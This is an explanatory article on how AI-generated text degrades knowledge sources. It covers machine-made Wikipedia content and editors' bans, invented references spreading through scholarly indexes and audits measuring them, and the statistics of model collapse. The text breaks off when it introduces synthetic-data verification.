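Programs wrote large parts of some Wikipedia editions before chatbots existed. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that automatic tools generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic. Bots also wrote much of the Swedish edition and the one in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. These articles can be well grounded. The first Wikipedia bot turned US census results into articles, and a population figure that a program copies from a census table still comes from a count of people.

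Some editors use machine translation to add text in languages they cannot read. Volunteers for four African-language editions told *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that 40 to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages.

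These passages can be wrong about the language as well as the world. English has so much other text that a few thousand clumsy articles will hardly affect a model, but for languages with few speakers, Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of text online. If a translation program invents a Greenlandic word and a user pastes it into an article, a later model may learn it as real Greenlandic, and the next user's translation may contain it again. No Greenlander ever used the word for anything, so it has no history of use from which a model could inherit a referent. The reporting documents the bad articles but does not measure how much worse they have made any model.

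About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The only active administrator, Kenneth Wehr, who had studied the language, had to find and delete machine-made nonsense on his own. He asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed in 2025. Any remaining articles were to move to the Incubator, a site for trial editions. Closing the edition prevents new errors there but does not remove copies of earlier ones from old web archives.

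English Wikipedia has a similar problem with translations into English, though it has more people to deal with it. The Open Knowledge Association pays translators who use language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors chose to restrict these translators instead of banning the project. A translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for text that fails verification can be blocked if they add such text again.

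### From speedy deletion to a near-total ban

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a week of discussion, while a chatbot can write one in less than a minute. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors therefore let administrators delete some AI-written articles immediately. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists the signs that made an article eligible, including leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and references to papers that did not exist or had nothing to do with the subject.

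In November 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a short guideline against using models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, they replaced it with one that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite text in new or existing articles. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for basic corrections to their own writing, if they review them and the model adds no content, and they may use models for translation under separate rules. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support. German Wikipedia had adopted a similar ban in February, with almost two-thirds in favour, and Ukrainian Wikipedia followed in May.

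English Wikipedia most recently changed its deletion rule in August 2026. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that the rule now covers "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and lists more technical signs of model output. A high detector score is still not enough for speedy deletion, because detectors make mistakes and some people write like chatbots.

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023, does much of the daily work. Its members look for suspicious wording, compare sentences with their sources, and then check the same user's other edits. One volunteer has built a tool to find mismatches between claims and citations, though Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the project, says it makes mistakes too.

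The ban cannot stop people from using models secretly, but it changes who has to do the checking. Wiki Education's staff spent far more time cleaning up the flagged articles than the students had probably spent creating them. Under the ban, editors can remove pasted text because a chatbot wrote it, without first proving that each sentence is unsupported, though they will also remove some accurate text.

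### Fewer readers, and perhaps fewer volunteers

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. An apparent surge of readers from Brazil had turned out to be mostly bots, and the fall became visible only after the foundation tightened its rules for recognising them. Pew Research Center puts bot views in 2025 at more than 88 billion. The foundation attributes the loss of readers to chatbots and search summaries that answer questions with Wikipedia's content, and warns that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. In its draft plan of April 2026, it calls the change structural. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, considers the fall significant but "not catastrophic", according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026).

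The longer trends are mixed. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the foundation's board, compares 2016 with 2025. New registrations fell by 36%, from 317,000 to 202,000 a month, while the number of edits rose by 37%. Henner also says that article quality has never been better. AI cannot have caused all of the fall in registrations, because the comparison starts six years before ChatGPT, and Henner puts more weight on young people's changing habits. But newcomers usually start as readers who notice a mistake, and people who get the same sentence from a chatbot can't edit it there.

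Reports from 2026 on the most committed volunteers are also mixed. *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported in June that the English edition had reached a milestone in its number of highly active editors. In April it had reported a new drop in active administrators, who carry out speedy deletions.

### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. 404 Media attributes its errors to the lack of human vetting. *What Did Elon Change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly the whole site with English Wikipedia and found that much of the text was closely derived from Wikipedia, although the articles were much longer. The citations differed more than the text, with many more references to websites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens to the neo-Nazi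 forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

Other companies' chatbots have cited Grokipedia as a source. In January 2026, the *Guardian* asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and it cited Grokipedia nine times. The newspaper chose the questions, so the count doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Such citations create a new route for circular sourcing. If Grok repeats a mistake from Wikipedia in Grokipedia and a chatbot cites Grokipedia for it, a user who then checks Wikipedia will seem to have found a second source.

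### Is Wikipedia holding up?

The evidence so far is fairly encouraging for the English edition. Most of its articles are older than ChatGPT, the measured share of new articles with AI-written text was small in 2024, and editors have tightened the rules three times since August 2025. Wiki Education's results suggest that many newcomers stop pasting chatbot text once somebody explains the problem. Editors can also restore earlier versions of damaged articles from the edit history.

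Wikipedia's weak point is the limited number of people willing to open the sources. AI has made plausible sentences with footnotes easy to produce, but checking one still takes a person with access to the source and often some knowledge of the subject. A popular article has many such readers. Greenlandic Wikipedia had one administrator, and an obscure article in English may have nobody to check it. Suppose a new editor pastes in a paragraph that gives the frog's eggs a colour no one has recorded and cites the biologist's paper. The paper is real, relevant and reliable, so the paragraph will probably stay until somebody reads the paper and finds that it doesn't mention the eggs.

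## Do invented references become part of the scholarly record?

Wikipedia's editors treat scholarly papers as some of their best sources, partly because each paper lists the works behind its claims. Some of those works don't exist, because a language model can make up a reference as easily as it writes any other text, and a writer who doesn't look it up may leave it in. Once papers have cited an invented work, a scholarly search engine may list it, and people and models can copy the reference from there.

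### A paper that Ben Williamson never wrote

Ben Williamson studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh and edits the journal *Learning, Media and Technology*. In December 2025 he found that a submitted manuscript cited an article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication", supposedly published in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. He had published in that journal and worked on all three subjects in the title, as he recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026). A web search turned up the same title with a different year and journal, and with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Williamson had written with Piattoeva before, but they had not written this article.

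He then found several versions of the article, with different dates, journals and co-authors. Science News Explores' *Don't trust AI for help with citations, science-fair judges warn* reports that 42 papers had cited one version, a number that later rose to at least 77. Williamson considers most of the citing papers poor and suspects that models wrote most of them, but at least one appeared in a reputable journal.

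The article could collect citations because of how Google Scholar builds its index. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper and tries to match them to documents already found. If nothing matches, it can create an entry from the reference alone, labelled as a citation and usually without a link to any text. This is useful for books that exist only in print, but it also gives an invented article an entry and a citation count, which library catalogues and reference managers may then copy. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about Williamson's article and got the reply that it was real, with a pointer to a journal's web page that had cited it.

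It isn't certain that a model invented the title. Tay found papers citing it dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but their sources were so poor that the dates may be wrong. The differences between the versions suggest that the title arose more than once, since people who copy a reference usually keep its journal and year. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a follow-up analysis, which found that models build such references in predictable ways from real authors, journals, dates and keywords. The 77 citations are therefore probably a mixture of copies and new inventions.

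People can spread an invented reference without help from a model. The statistician Pieter Kroonenberg once tried to find an article called "The art of writing a scientific article". Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reports that neither the article nor its journal existed. Harzing's *The mystery of the phantom reference* traced it to the publisher Elsevier, which had made it up to show authors how to format references. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science, a citation database, had cited it.

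The last step, from published papers back into a model, has the least evidence. Models train on open-access papers, so their training data includes invented references. Tay doubts that this leads models to repeat one, because any single reference is such a tiny part of the data, but knows of no study that has tested it.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a laboratory technique that doesn't exist, is some evidence that models can preserve a rare error. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on published papers. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov searched for the phrase and found several more papers, most of them with authors from Iran. He suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. A program that digitised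 the page may have read straight across both columns, joining "vegetative" in one to words in the other.

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it cannot have put the phrase into the papers that the chemist and Magazinov first found. But the phrase kept spreading. Language Hat's *vegetative electron microscopy* quotes a later count of nearly two dozen articles, including one from 2024 whose senior author was an editor at Elsevier. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds, Elsevier defends its use* reports that Elsevier was "content" with the wording.

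Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to the data that models learn from. They gave several models passages from two digitised 1950s papers and checked whether the models continued with the nonsense phrase (Freethink, *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real — it's not*). A model that did so had probably seen the faulty text in training. The researchers concluded that AI systems had preserved and reinforced the error, which they call a "digital fossil".

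This weakens Tay's argument from rarity, since a model can evidently learn a very rare string and reproduce it when the surrounding words match. It does not prove that a chatbot wrote the phrase into any particular paper. Removing the phrase from future training data would be awkward too. Information for Practice's *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* points out that a keyword filter would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

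### Invented, garbled and unsupported

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, note that a reference implies both that a source exists and that it supports what the writer says. When a reference is invented, the first claim is false. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine a reference to a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session mental health treatment, credited to Schleider, Abel and Weisz in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. All three researchers are real and have published together, and the volume number fits the year. The reference also has a plausible DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to a work so that readers can find it online, but the code doesn't lead to anything.

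Other references point to a real work but get its details wrong. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited a preprint of his under an altered title, as an article in *Nature*, with a DOI that did not lead to it. A determined reader could still have identified the preprint, and the journal later corrected the reference. Some cases are harder to classify. One paper at a machine learning conference credited "DeepFM", the title of a real paper on predicting clicks, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who wrote a different paper. A reader could tell which paper was meant only from the sentence that cites it.

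Researchers distinguish invented references from garbled ones in different ways, which affects their counts. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count a real title with a substantially wrong list of authors as a hallucinated reference. So does *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers on computing education. One of these references had the right title and venue but listed prominent scholars in the field, none of whom had written the paper. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, count only titles that do not exist.

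Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write six literature reviews on mental health. Of the 176 references in the reviews, nearly 20% were invented and 45% of the rest contained errors, often in the DOI, so fewer than half were entirely correct.

A reference can also be correct in every detail but not support the claim it is cited for. This was the most common fault in the AI-written Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education checked. Zhao and colleagues consider it more common in scholarship than invented titles, but nobody has measured it on a similar scale, because checking it requires reading each source. It was also a problem before chatbots. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* cites systematic reviews in which about one in four references in medical journals contained an error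 of some kind.

### How common are invented references?

Zhao and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated between 2020 and 2025. They matched 95.1% of them in two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Many of the remaining references were to news articles and other non-academic sources, or had titles that the software had misread. After the non-academic sources were excluded and the misread titles corrected, 1.54% remained unmatched, and a search of Google Scholar then found some of those. Because a few real works could not be matched even before ChatGPT, Zhao and colleagues treated the rate up to late 2022 as ordinary error and attributed only the later rise to language models.

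By August 2025, the rise amounted to 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (journal articles), and 0.39% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science). On SSRN (social science and law), it was 1.91%, or about one reference in 50. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones.

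The method would attribute any rise in unmatched references after 2022 to models, even if part of it had another cause. It could also undercount invented references, because the final search treats a title as real if several papers have already cited it. "Education governance and datafication" could pass on that rule, so the audit may miss the inventions that have spread furthest. Still, Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that Google Scholar already listed but that they could not link to any real publication.

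Topaz and colleagues also audited about 2.5 million papers, all from PubMed Central, and found far fewer invented references. ThePrint gives their total as 4,046 in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits, may explain part of the difference. Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, about 97 million of 126 million, and invented works are probably more common among the rest. Both audits found a steep increase. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz and colleagues found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first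 seven weeks of 2026.

Naddaf and Quill's investigation for *Nature* supports the higher estimates. The company Grounded AI ran its reference checker on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, or about one in 62 of all the publications scanned. If that rate held everywhere, more than 110,000 publications from 2025 would be affected. The rate would probably have been higher if the journalists had checked more than 100 by hand.

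Computer science conferences have had the closest scrutiny. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 hallucinated references in 51 of them (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). At least 13 came from a single paper. Three or more reviewers had read each paper, yet some of the hallucinated references were crude, such as one credited to "Firstname Lastname and Others". GPTZero sells the tool it used, but it published the references, so anyone can look them up.

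For ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submitted papers and flagged 9,000 for people to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained at least one flagged reference. The organisers told *Nature* that they rejected the papers with hallucinated references but would not say how many, so the flags do not show what share of references were invented.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from three language technology conferences and found nearly 300 with hallucinated references, half of them from the most recent meeting. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues looked at research on AI in education and related fields. They stress that a reference they could not verify may be an ordinary mistake.

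| Audit | Sample | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in four collections, 2020–2025 | Title searches; rise above the earlier error rate | 0.21–1.91% of references, August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million PubMed Central papers, 2023–2026 | Title checks on references with an identifier | 0.36% of papers, early 2026 |
| Naddaf and Quill | 4,000 publications from five publishers, 2025 | Software, then 100 checked by hand | 1.6% of publications |
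| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers, 2025 | Software, then confirmation of each case | 1.1% of papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers from three language technology conferences, 2025 | Search for works that cannot be traced | 2.6% of papers |
| Han and colleagues | 3,200 papers on AI in education and related fields, 2023–2025 | Search for references that cannot be verified, with some checked by hand | 2.2% of papers |

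Courts face the same problem. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 cases involving material that AI invented in his public database by November 2025.

### Polished prose is a different matter

Far more papers contain model-polished wording than invented references. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used words that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release to estimate how many abstracts models had processed. They reported in *Science Advances* (2025) that the share was at least 13.5% in 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers, and up to about 9% in mathematics papers and the *Nature* journals. Their data end in September 2024, so the shares are probably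 higher now.

Such wording does not by itself harm evidential grounding. If the biologist who measured the frog writes her description in rough English and has a model improve it, the 24-millimetre length still comes from her calipers.

Jenna DeLuca, who checks research integrity for an international science fair, gave a chatbot a list of real references and asked it only to format them, but it added false details. An author who uses a model only for style and formatting can therefore still publish a reference to a work that does not exist if they don't notice the changes.

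Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in arXiv subfields with more model-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with stronger signs of it. This is probably because authors who let a model write their sentences often let it suggest their sources too.

### Checks, bans and corrections

Some editors now check references before they send a paper to reviewers. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and she does not let the authors resubmit. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool to screen submissions to all the journals it owns.

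People still need to confirm what these tools find. Of the 100 publications that Grounded AI ranked as most suspicious in an analysis for *Nature*, 22 turned out to cite genuine works, and 13 remained unclear. Language models are worse at judging references. In *GhostCite* (2026), models asked to tell real references from false ones were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

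Penalties have become stricter. NeurIPS treats hallucinated references as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance, and ICLR has a similar policy. arXiv bans researchers from posting for a year if a submission contains references that an AI tool invented, according to a *Nature* report that Mind Matters quotes. Journal publishers' policies vary more. Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions.

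Many invented references still get through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Joe Shockman, chief executive of Grounded AI, is more optimistic because his company's tool flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work. Both can be right if journals keep out invented references mostly by rejecting papers, and seldom remove them from the papers they accept.

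Corrections after publication are rare. Maxim Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. In one attempted correction described by Retraction Watch, an author's new reference list for an article in a Springer journal contained more works that did not exist. Retraction makes less sense when the invented source is in an introduction, where it may not affect the experiment. In a review that treats published studies as its data, an invented source amounts to made-up data, and the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that institutions should treat it as research misconduct.

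### What a DOI can prove

Journals could simply require a working DOI for every reference. This would catch the invented article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz, as long as somebody followed the link. The checker would also have to compare the linked page with the reference, because models sometimes attach a real identifier to the wrong title. Several of the hallucinated references at NeurIPS had preprint numbers that led to unrelated papers. Many real works also have no DOI, so a journal that insisted on one would exclude them. A tool that tests only the DOIs it finds will miss invented works that lack one.

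Search tools for scholars can prevent invented references more directly. In a design that Tay describes, the tool searches a closed database in which every passage has its own code. The model writes its answer and cites the passages it used only by their codes. An ordinary program then confirms that each code is in the database and replaces it with the stored reference. The model never writes an author or a title, so it cannot make one up.

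However, a work can exist without being any good. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports on AI-generated papers that are credited to made-up researchers, have real DOIs, and appear in Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. Every check that such a paper exists will succeed, even if no one did the research it describes.

A DOI leads to the right paper even when that paper does not contain what another author cites it for. Programs that compare a sentence with its source can help, but Tay considers none of them foolproof.

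## Why can training on model-written text make later models worse?

A model trained on another model's output learns the earlier model's errors along with its facts, and adds errors of its own. Over many generations of models, this can lead to model collapse, a growing loss of accuracy and variety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of it, based on a cycle in which researchers fit a model to some data, use it to generate a new data set, and fit the next model to that.

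### Three sources of error

The main source of error is sampling. A model's output is a finite sample of everything it could produce, so it can miss rare items by chance. Larger samples reduce this error, and an infinite sample would remove it.

A model may also be unable to represent the data it learns from. Suppose the males of a frog species are about 20 millimetres long and the females about 30. A model that can only fit a single bell curve will put the peak near 25 millimetres, where there are hardly any frogs, and measuring more frogs will not help. If this were the only kind of error, it would occur just once, because a second model trained on the first model's output could reproduce its bell curve perfectly.

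Training can also introduce errors, even with unlimited data. The procedure that adjusts a model's parameters may favour some solutions over others or optimise a slightly wrong objective.

These errors compound because the next model trains on them. If a badly trained model gives a small probability to a wrong frog length, some of the pages it writes will contain that length. The next model learns the wrong length just as it learns the right one, and adds its own sampling and training errors. Errors sometimes cancel, but Shumailov and colleagues found that they usually add up.

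### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The effect of sampling alone is easiest to see with a normal distribution. Suppose the lengths of adult frogs of another species are normally distributed, with a mean of 24 millimetres and a variance of 4 square millimetres (a standard deviation of 2 millimetres). A model of these lengths needs only the mean and the variance, and the first model has both exactly right. It generates n lengths. The second model uses the mean and variance of those lengths to generate n more, and so on.

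The variance tends to shrink because the values in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. Write μ for the true mean, m for the sample mean and σ² for the true variance. For any sample,

sum of (x − μ)² = sum of (x − m)² + n(m − μ)²

The left side is nσ² on average. The last term is σ² on average, because the mean of n independent values has a variance of σ²/n. This leaves (n − 1)σ² for the sum of squared distances from the sample mean. The standard fit divides that sum by n, so

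expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With n = 100, it falls by 1% per generation and halves after about 69.

When variance shrinks, the most extreme values become rarer by the largest factor. At the original variance, about 1 frog in 160 is 29 millimetres or longer. At half that variance and the same mean, about 1 in 5,000 is that long.

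Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The correction keeps the variance constant when averaged over many runs. However, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and repeated multiplication shrinks it in a typical run even when the factors average 1. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. With n = 100, the variance in a typical corrected run halves in roughly 70 generations.

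The mean also drifts, because each new sample mean differs slightly from the previous one and nothing corrects it towards the mean of the real frogs. With the corrected variance, the expected squared error of the mean after 100 generations equals the original variance, which corresponds to an error of about 2 millimetres. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the distance from the original distribution grows without limit in Shumailov and colleagues' proof because of this drift, not because of the shrinking variance.

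### A fact found in one document out of 10,000

Text contains separate facts as well as quantities, and a fact can disappear entirely. Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and that a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If it writes 10,000 documents, the probability that none of them mentions the fact is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the new documents replace the old ones, any fact missing from the new ones is lost permanently, because the next model has nowhere to learn it. Common facts are much less likely to be lost. A fact expected to appear in three of the new documents has about a 5% chance of appearing in none, and one expected to appear in ten has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance.

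The chance that a rare fact has been lost grows with each generation. By the tenth, a fact that started in one document has disappeared in about 84% of runs. In the other 16%, it has spread to an average of about six documents. An equally rare mistake has the same chance of surviving, because sampling does not depend on whether a statement is true.

This matters for evidential grounding because first-hand reports are often rare. Thousands of documents say that frogs are amphibians, but only one person may have measured the length of a particular frog. If her report is missing from the sample, a later model can only estimate that frog's length from what it has learned about similar frogs.

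Schaeffer and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to argue that *total* collapse, in which a model can produce only one output, is not a practical threat. The expected number of generations before total collapse grows with the number and variety of documents. Given roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing that collapse had begun. This is reassuring for language as a whole, but a fact that appears in only one document can disappear in a single generation, and they expect some rare material to be lost.

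How much is at risk depends on how quickly frequencies fall from common items to rare ones. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the frequency of the item of rank i is proportional to 1/i^β, as is roughly true of words. A model trained on T samples then covers about the T^(1/β) most common items. If β is 1.5, a hundred times as much data covers only about 22 times as many items.

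Developers also deliberately cut off rare material when a model generates text. Many systems choose each token from only the most likely ones, or lower the "temperature", a setting that makes likely tokens even likelier. The text becomes more coherent but loses unusual facts and wordings that the model had learned.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tested the cycle on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity on test text from 115 to 34 (lower means better prediction). They then gave the model the training text in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64 after each, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this data set and continued for nine generations.

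When later models were trained on none of the original data, their perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original data was mixed in at every generation, the models got only slightly worse. Later models lost variety, writing more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but they also made new errors, writing some text that the first model would hardly ever have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

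Repetition was common, so the researchers tried penalising it. That made things worse, roughly doubling the perplexity.

The experiment showed that a language model can collapse within a few generations, but its conditions made collapse more likely. The model was tiny by current standards. It also generated text by beam search, which favours highly probable continuations and so discards unusual ones. Most importantly, the main version of the experiment used no human text after the first round, and keeping a tenth of that text prevented most of the damage.

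### What changes when the old data stays

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when each generation's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. It works out the answer for linear regression, which estimates a straight-line relationship from noisy examples. Each model labels a new batch of examples, with fresh random noise, and the next model learns from that batch and all the earlier data.

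Under replacement, every round of noise has its full effect, so the test error after n generations is n times that of the first model. Under accumulation, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise shifts the estimate by 1/i as much, and so adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is therefore

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the first model's error. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

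Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a case in which each data set is entirely model-written but larger than the last, with the ith set i times the size of the first. The error then grows slowly but without limit, as the logarithm of the number of generations. A larger artificial sample therefore helps, but not as much as keeping the original data. The table gives approximate test errors as multiples of the first model's error. For comparison, the last column assumes that all the data accumulated so far is real.

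| Generation | Replacement, same size | Replacement, growing size | Accumulation | All data real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Replacement can also be stable if the data sets grow quickly enough. If each one were twice as large as the last, the errors would add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, so their total would never reach twice the first error. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved results of this kind for linear regression and normal distributions. His results hold for almost every individual run, while earlier proofs covered only the average. He found that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or people keep the old data.

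*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the ceiling under accumulation from linear regression to a wider class of statistical models, provided that the original data remains in use. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) derives a looser ceiling of 1 + π²/6 times the initial error in its own setting. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard assumptions even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it constructs artificial cases in which collapse still happens arbitrarily fast.

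Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Test error rose for every model when the data was replaced, and it rose faster at lower temperatures. When the data accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tests how well later models preserve a starting collection, regardless of who wrote it.

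Average error can stay stable even as later models lose rare details. In one experiment with pictures of faces, adding model-made pictures to the existing training data, instead of replacing it, greatly slowed the decline in quality. Later models still produced the main kinds of variation, but they seemed to have stopped producing glasses and accessories.

### How 1% can stop improvement

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It found that even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic, a model can stop improving as its training set grows.

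They too studied linear regression, but with one mixture of real and synthetic data instead of a series of generations. Let n be the total number of examples, d the number of quantities to estimate, σ² the noise, p the synthetic share, and c² the mismatch between the pattern in the synthetic data and the real one. When n is much larger than d, the test error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

More data reduces the first term towards zero but has no effect on the second. Suppose that σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100. With 1% synthetic data, the second term is 0.0001, and the first term falls to that size at a million examples. With 10% synthetic data, the second term is 0.01, and the first term falls to that size at only 10,000 examples. Beyond these points, adding more data helps less and less.

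So 1% synthetic data can stop improvement, but in this example only once the error is already very small, which is much milder than the term "collapse" suggests. The formula also assumes that the learner treats real and synthetic data alike. A learner that could identify the synthetic examples would do best to ignore them once it had enough real ones.

The two results are compatible because they differ in three ways:

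- **What counts as collapse.** For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, it means that the error grows without limit. For Dohmatob and colleagues, it is enough that the error stops falling when it would have continued to fall with real data.
- **How wrong the synthetic data is.** Dohmatob and colleagues fix the mismatch c² in advance, and it does not shrink as the data set grows. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' calculation, the mismatch comes only from random noise in earlier fits, so a better first model makes all later data better.
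- **What grows.** Dohmatob and colleagues increase the size of one mixture, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues increase the number of generations.

The table supports both. After 100 generations of accumulation, the error is only 1.63 times the first model's. But if all that data had been real, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first model's, so the 99 additional batches have not improved the model. Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. In one case, a team found that its image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, and called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

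The effect also depends on whether synthetic text leaves facts out or gets them wrong. *A Tale of Tails* describes a learner whose synthetic data contains only correct answers but omits the rare ones. When a small share of real data is mixed in, the error plateaus for a long time, then starts falling again because the real documents eventually supply what was missing. The smaller the real share, the longer this takes. *Strong Model Collapse* describes synthetic data that contradicts the real data, in which case the plateau never ends. Similarly, a thousand pages that never mention the colour of a frog's eggs only make the one correct report harder to find, but if they give the wrong colour, they contradict it.

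Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and model-written children's stories. Moderate amounts of model-written text slowed improvement. The researchers expected improvement to stop completely, but did not observe this. When trained only on model-written stories, larger models did better than smaller ones with less data but worse with more.

### What a verifier adds

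In all these cycles, nobody checks a model's output before the next model learns from it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a verifier, which can be a person or a better model, to decide whether each synthetic example goes into training.

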